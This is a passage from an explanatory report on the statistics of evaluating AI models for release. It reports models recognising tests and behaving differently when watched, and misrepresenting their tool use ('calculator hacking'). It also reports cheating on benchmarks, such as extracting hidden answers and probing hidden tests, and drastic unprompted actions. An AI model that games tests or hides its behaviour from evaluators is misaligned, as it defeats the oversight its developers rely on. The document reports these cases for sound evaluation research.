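4. Extend the line to the scale of use. Among 100,000 requests, about one should be a one-in-100,000 case.

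Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics on the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect a straight line.

Suppose that the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 request has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75 again, giving 5.18 and then 3.89, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. So the worst of 100,000 requests should work about once in 50 attempts, although the worst in the suite worked only once in 1,000.

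The developer may also want the chance that at least one of $n$ requests gets a harmful answer, with one answer each:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even if no single request is dangerous. With 100,000 requests that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of eliciting a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the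 risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions, again with small errors. Such answers may be weak evidence of what a model does in open-ended work, though.

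None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Each line is based on only ten points, so a forecast can also change with the sample. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the simulated "deployment" requests from the same source, but real users may ask for different things, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

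### Models that recognise a test

A safety score indicates how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

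This can create a false improvement. For example, two models might each break a rule in 2% of the trials they do not recognise as tests and in none of those they do. If the incumbent recognises 20% of the tests, its measured violation rate is 1.6%. A candidate that recognises 60% has a measured rate of 0.8%, half the incumbent's, even though both would break the rule equally often in real use.

Current models can tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and had it classify each as a test or a real conversation. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in each of six groups of tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

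A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In 26.8% of trials testing for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Counting these mentions may miss cases where the model was aware of the test but didn't write it down.

Measures of evaluation awareness can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model's stated awareness was higher than that of recent predecessors, while Petri's data suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed that the Petri result was wrong. Evaluation awareness remains a problem in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

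To make Petri's scenarios more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions for version 2.0 to add concrete names and background, and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together these changes reduced stated awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten instructions alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%.

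As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was more likely because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious, and some models had missed them, than because the models were behaving better.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can start from real scenarios instead of making invented ones more realistic. OpenAI has published work on such "production evaluations" since December 2025. In the version by Williams and colleagues, the developer takes a random sample of conversations with the incumbent model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and a judge model checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The developer uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after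 release, and can later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

These tests were much harder for GPT-5.2 to distinguish from real use. It classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They compared their simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI picks from real conversations because they made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

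Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less computation than the simulation, and it did surprisingly well. The simulation beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. These cases matter most for a regression gate, although the developer cannot know in advance which they will be.

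The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. The simulation was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before release if it had been run on GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared.

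Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools used in coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated record side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

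Outside researchers cannot access a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

Even a large sample of real traffic will probably miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation. That would not help with a failure that depends on a new feature, such as a tool the incumbent never had, because no old conversation would include that feature.

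## How are answers graded, and how much error does the grader add?

A pass rate is calculated from a grader's verdicts, so it reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail 3% of the time.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code works well for grading tasks whose results can be checked exactly. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, passes an agent if the final database is identical to the expected one and a search for the exact text of each required piece of information finds it in the agent's replies. This kind of grader is cheap and fast, and its results are consistent. But it can fail a correct reply over wording, such as when an agent writes "5 May" and the grader searches for "May 5".

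Rigid checks of this kind can make a model score far below its ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research. Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After these problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive agent harness, it scored 95%.

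A judge model can assess qualities that code can't, such as whether a reply explains a refusal clearly. However, its verdict may change when someone rewords or reformats the material or reorders the answers, according to *Relative Bias* (2025). Judges also tend to give higher scores to long answers, confident answers and their own answers. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, letting each judge answer "Unknown", and comparing the judges' verdicts with human experts' verdicts.

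Human ratings are the usual standard for checking a judge, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, notes that another group of raters would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may be unavailable when newer models arrive. If a developer compares a candidate's human ratings with ratings the incumbent received last year, the difference may therefore come from the change of raters. It is safer to have the same people rate both models' answers together, without knowing which model wrote which.

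Model judges and people often disagree on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Some of that disagreement arises because people are inconsistent with one another.

The developer also chooses whether to grade the outcome or the transcript. Even an outcome grader can be too narrow. On one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked it as a failure. Transcripts show how the agent got its result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier trials. A grader that checked only the finished code would have missed this.

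### One success in several attempts, or success every time

When a developer runs each task several times, there are two common ways to combine the trials. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. With a pass probability of $p$ on each independent trial, pass^k is $p^k$, as in the test for admitting regression tasks, and

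$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At a 75% success rate, pass@3 is about 98%, against 42% for pass^3.

pass@k suits a product that can recognise a good attempt, such as a coding tool that drafts three repairs, runs the tests on each and keeps one that passes. A customer-service agent needs pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt and the company wants all of them to go well. For harmful requests, the pass@k formula gives an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts.

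*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k as a measure of reliability. The best agents it tested, built on models such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

In practice, the developer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both measures from $n$ trials of a task, of which $c$ passed:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

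Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ trials. Suppose 15 of 20 trials pass. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 trials. Ten contain only failures and 455 contain only passes, so the estimates are 99.1% for pass@3 and 39.9% for pass^3.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the pass@k estimator, warns that putting the observed pass rate, $c/n$, into the simpler pass@k formula underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model passes a task half the time and the developer runs three trials. The true pass@3 is 87.5%, but the shortcut averages 75% over many repetitions. The same shortcut overestimates pass^3, averaging 25% when the true value is 12.5%.

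The developer should calculate these measures for each task and then average them over the suite. A suite score of 75% could mean that the model has a 75% chance of passing each task, which gives a pass^3 of 42%. It could also mean that the model always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, which makes both pass@3 and pass^3 75%. A candidate can match the incumbent's average pass rate and still be much less reliable.

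### Partial credit and averages

Pass/fail scoring treats all failures alike. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at the start.

Partial credit can also hide a drop in completed tasks. Suppose each of 100 refund tasks has three equally weighted steps. The incumbent completes 80 tasks and fails the other 20 at the first step, for an average of 80%. The candidate completes 70 and gets two steps right on the other 30, for an average of 90%. The score rises by 10 points, but 10 fewer customers get their refund, so the developer should also report the share of completed tasks.

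Averaging over slices can hide an even larger loss. The candidate's 3-point deficit in the invented 500-task comparison could break down like this:

| Slice | Tasks | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security repairs | 50 | 45 (90.0%) | 20 (40.0%) |
| All other tasks | 450 | 365 (81.1%) | 375 (83.3%) |
| Whole suite | 500 | 410 (82.0%) | 395 (79.0%) |

The candidate completes less than half as many security repairs as before and does slightly better on everything else. If the developer gives the two slices equal weight instead of averaging over tasks, the same results show a fall of 24 points, from 85.6% to 61.7%. Averaging over tasks makes sense if the suite has the same mix of tasks as real use, but security mistakes may do far more harm than their share of the tasks suggests. The simplest precaution is to report every important slice separately.

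### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 of a candidate's answers and flags 5% of them as harmful. To estimate how many are actually harmful, the developer needs to know the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless answers it does not flag. This judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

The flagged answers are a mixture of correct flags and false ones:

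$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.05+0.97-1}{0.90+0.97-1} \approx 2.3\%$$

About 230 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 207 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,770 harmless answers, or 293, so more than half of its 500 flags are wrong.

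Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example overstates rates below 23% and understates rates above it. Judge error also makes changes look smaller. If the next candidate halves the true rate of harmful answers, the flagged rate falls only from 5% to 4%.

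The developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people have labelled as well. This adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. With $p$ for the observed rate, $\theta$ for the corrected rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

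where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has read, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set.

If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval around 2.3% would be plus or minus 0.5 points. If those rates are instead estimated from 300 randomly chosen answers, about 7 of them harmful, the interval widens to plus or minus 2.3 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. The formula is rough with so few harmful answers, and Lee and colleagues give a version adjusted for small samples. Grading a million more answers with the judge would barely narrow the interval, because only the first term under the square root would shrink.

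The developer could also ignore the judge and use the 300 human labels directly, which gives a narrower interval than the correction does, plus or minus 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and the corrected estimate didn't have a lower variance than human labels alone for any of the seven. The correction did have an advantage on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

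### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general method for combining a small labelled sample with many machine predictions. The developer subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest.

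Suppose people find 7 of the 300 labelled answers harmful (2.3%) and the judge flags 16 of the same 300 (5.3%). The judge's rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 3 points from its 5% rate on the whole set gives an estimate of 2%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adjusts it by only part of what the judge's labels suggest:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{rest}} - \bar J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

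Here $\bar Y_{\text{human}}$ is the rate people found in the labelled sample, and the two $\bar J$ terms are the judge's rates on the remaining answers and on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the human rate. The best value in this example is about 0.4, which gives $2.3\% + 0.4 \times (5.0\% - 5.3\%)$, or about 2.2%.

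Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Their formulas give these intervals for the example, with 300 human labels and 10,000 judge labels:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±2.3 points |
| PPI | ±2.0 points |
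| Human labels alone | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points |

PPI++ is the only one of the three judge-based methods that improves on human labels alone, and the gain is modest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

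$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.36, so the 300 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 460 human labels alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below about 0.2. The judge in the example falls short of 0.4 even though it agrees with people on 97% of the answers, which is easy when nearly every answer is harmless.

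People must label a random sample of the answers, and the developer must tune the judge's prompt on other data. Otherwise, the judge will look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the rest. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or version, but 30 is far too few for rare failures. If 2.3% of answers are harmful, about half of all samples of 30 would contain none.

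### When the judge's errors change

If a judge made the same mistakes on every model, a developer could label one calibration set and reuse it for each new candidate. Lee and colleagues show that in that case the sensitivity and specificity correction remains valid even when the models' true rates differ. PPI needs new labels for each model, which costs more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a case where the judges' error rates differed between models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, with confidence intervals that excluded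 zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

These judges were poor, but a good judge can also produce misleading results. Suppose the next candidate gives harmful answers at the same 2.3% rate as before but writes in a more technical style, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.96. With the old calibration, the corrected rate would be 3.4%, so the developer would see an increase of about half even though the true rate had not changed.

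High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. In an example from Arawjo, six judge models together scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Their agreement with human raters was 0.66 (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), which researchers conventionally call "substantial". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.00019$), but the human scores did not ($p = 0.47$). The judges had scored one topic too generously and another too harshly. After a correction based on PPI, the difference was no longer significant.

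Upgrading the judge causes the same problem in comparisons over time. If an upgrade raises specificity from 0.97 to 0.99, the flagged rate for an unchanged model drops from 5% to about 3%. A developer who compares the candidate's new score with the incumbent's old one would mistake the judge's improvement for the candidate's. Changing the judge's prompt can have a similar effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) suggests that choices between two answers are likely to change less than scores for single answers when the judge changes.

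The remedy is to record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and to save the models' answers. After an upgrade, the developer can run the new judge on the incumbent's saved answers and on the calibration set. As Fiedler notes, the developer can reuse the human labels.

### How to count trials in which the model cheated

A scoring rule can affect results more than any difference between models, even when the grader makes no mistakes. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to reveal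 hidden tests.

The estimate depended on how METR counted those trials:

| Treatment of cheating trials | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

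Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as instructed, but it can understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Discarding the trials left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

When comparing two versions, the developer should choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to both. The developer should also report the number of cheating trials separately, because an increase is a regression in behaviour whatever happens to the score. That count leaves out undetected cheating, which is scored as success, so a candidate that hides its cheating better than the incumbent will appear more capable.

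## How much do scores move when the model has not changed?

Even with a perfect grader and a fixed scoring rule, a model can get a different score each time it attempts the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The 3-point gap in the invented example is within that range.

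Small differences between runs can grow. In two runs of the same model on one task, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then searched for the faulty code in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the harness reset the software to the same state each time.

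### Data noise and prediction noise

*Prediction noise* is variation that arises because the same model answers the same question differently on each trial. *Data noise* arises because the developer sampled these questions and not other, equally good ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

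Here $A$ is the model's score on one trial, $x$ is the question, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the model's answer. The data variance measures how much the model's average score differs from question to question. The prediction variance measures how much its score varies between trials of the same question, averaged over all questions.

Suppose two models both score 50% on average. The first always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so all its variance is data variance. It gets the same score every time it runs on the same tasks, but a new sample might contain more of the kind it fails. The second has a 50% chance of passing each task, so all its variance is prediction variance. Its score changes from run to run, and using new tasks would add no variation. Both models have a total variance of 0.25, so a single run of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points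 for either one.

Real models fall between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of questions, one of word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another.

Repeated runs use the same questions, so they measure only prediction noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If neither model ever changes its answers, every run will show the same 2-point lead. But a different set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about 5 points, so the lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

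Averaging several trials per question also reduces only the prediction noise. With $n$ questions and $K$ trials of each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)}$$

Miller considers a model whose chance of passing varies across questions and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Running two trials per question cuts the total variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half, but more trials can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

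Averaging several runs can reduce the total error only modestly. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. Because variances add, this leaves about 1.5 points for data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the prediction noise between runs to about 0.5 points, but the total standard error falls only to 1.6.

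A standard deviation calculated from ten overall scores is a rough estimate. Wang recommends estimating prediction noise from the results on each question instead. In a simulation with 100 questions and five trials of each, an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

### Noise in a comparison of two models

When two models attempt the same questions, much of the data noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Prediction noise does not cancel, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the variation in the other's.

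Wang measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method, called *all-pairs comparison*, calculates the variance of the question-by-question score differences between every pair of models tested on a benchmark. When the data include several trials per question, it also splits this variance into data and prediction parts. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model.

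The total noise turned out to be predictable. For two models of similar accuracy $p$, with one trial per question,

$$\text{Var}[A-B] \approx p(1-p)$$

This is also the variance of one model's score, so the difference between the two scores has about the same standard error as a single score. If the models were tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large.

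Wang explains this by noting that models of similar accuracy have similar chances of passing each question. If each of two models passes a question with probability $u$, they get different results on it with probability $2u(1-u)$. Most questions are either easy or hard for a given model, and Wang describes their pass probabilities with a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. Averaging $2u(1-u)$ over that distribution gives exactly $p(1-p)$.

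In the invented 500-task example, the incumbent's accuracy of 82% gives a predicted variance of $0.82 \times 0.18 = 0.148$. The observed variance comes from the 65 discordant tasks:

$$\frac{40+25}{500} - \left(\frac{40-25}{500}\right)^2 = 0.129$$

The predicted standard error of the difference is therefore 1.7 points and the observed one 1.6. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.5 points.

When models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test, their results are nearly independent and the noise is larger than the rule predicts. The rule also may not hold for safety behaviour, because all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness.

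Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Averaging over trials therefore helps more in a comparison of two models than it does for a single score. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

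| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The rows with averaging apply when there are enough trials to remove most of the prediction noise. Wang expects even larger reductions for closely related models, such as two versions trained from the same checkpoint.

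### What should an error bar cover?

Researchers disagree about whether an error bar should include data noise. Wang says Terminal-Bench's error bars cover only the variation between runs, and calls this incorrect because most readers of a benchmark score care about the underlying ability rather than the specific questions.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) defends the narrower view for some purposes, including reporting results on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. It argues that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also aims to estimate accuracy on a fixed bank of questions.

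For the ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.9 points if it covers only prediction noise, and about plus or minus 3.1 points if it also covers data noise.

The narrow interval is right when the specific tasks in the suite are what matter. For example, if a regression suite consists of past production incidents, the developer wants to know whether the candidate model repeats those mistakes. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Most release decisions call for the wide interval, because users will give the model tasks that are not in the suite.

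Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Their calculation includes only the variation between runs, so it applies to improvements on the 500 tasks tested, not to improvements in fixing software bugs in general.

### Prompt format and temperature

Some choices in the harness shift the score in the same direction on every run, so repeated runs do not reveal their effect. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measured the effect of prompt format on models that answer questions about images. Labelling the options with capital instead of lowercase letters raised accuracy by an estimated 6 points, and using numbers raised it by 5.

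*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. According to the paper, adding questions does not reduce this kind of error. More questions narrow the confidence interval around a score that holds only for one prompt and one judge, so the interval becomes more likely to exclude the average score over other reasonable choices of prompt and judge.

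The *temperature* controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at 0. In the same experiment, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise. If a model answers a true/false question correctly 60% of the time, at temperature 0 it will always get that question right, and it will always get a question wrong if its chance was 40%. If its chances of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, lowering the temperature to 0 triples the data variance, which more trials cannot reduce. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Prediction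 noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

### Why temperature 0 does not make a model repeatable

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory give the same answer every time. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points in some combinations.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause of different outputs from an unchanged model to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest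 of the text may change as a result.

The lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower, and in a separate speed test 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

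Changing the hardware can also change scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations that varied the processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME 2024, accuracy varied by up to 9%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Hidden Measurement Error* describes this figure as a standard deviation, which would mean a wider range. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so three changed answers can move the score by 10 points. The 2025 study recommends calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones to reduce rounding errors.

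### Memory and time limits

An agent also needs a computer to work on, and the limits on that computer affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. The most generous had no limit, and its success rate was 6 points higher than the strictest setting's.

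Crashes explain only part of this. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible under the limit, such as installing large software packages.

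A memory limit can favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models installed a standard set of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others coded the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cutoff, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

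The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the baseline memory, scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic adds that time limits can affect scores, and that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. It gives no figures for either effect.

### What to hold constant and what to measure

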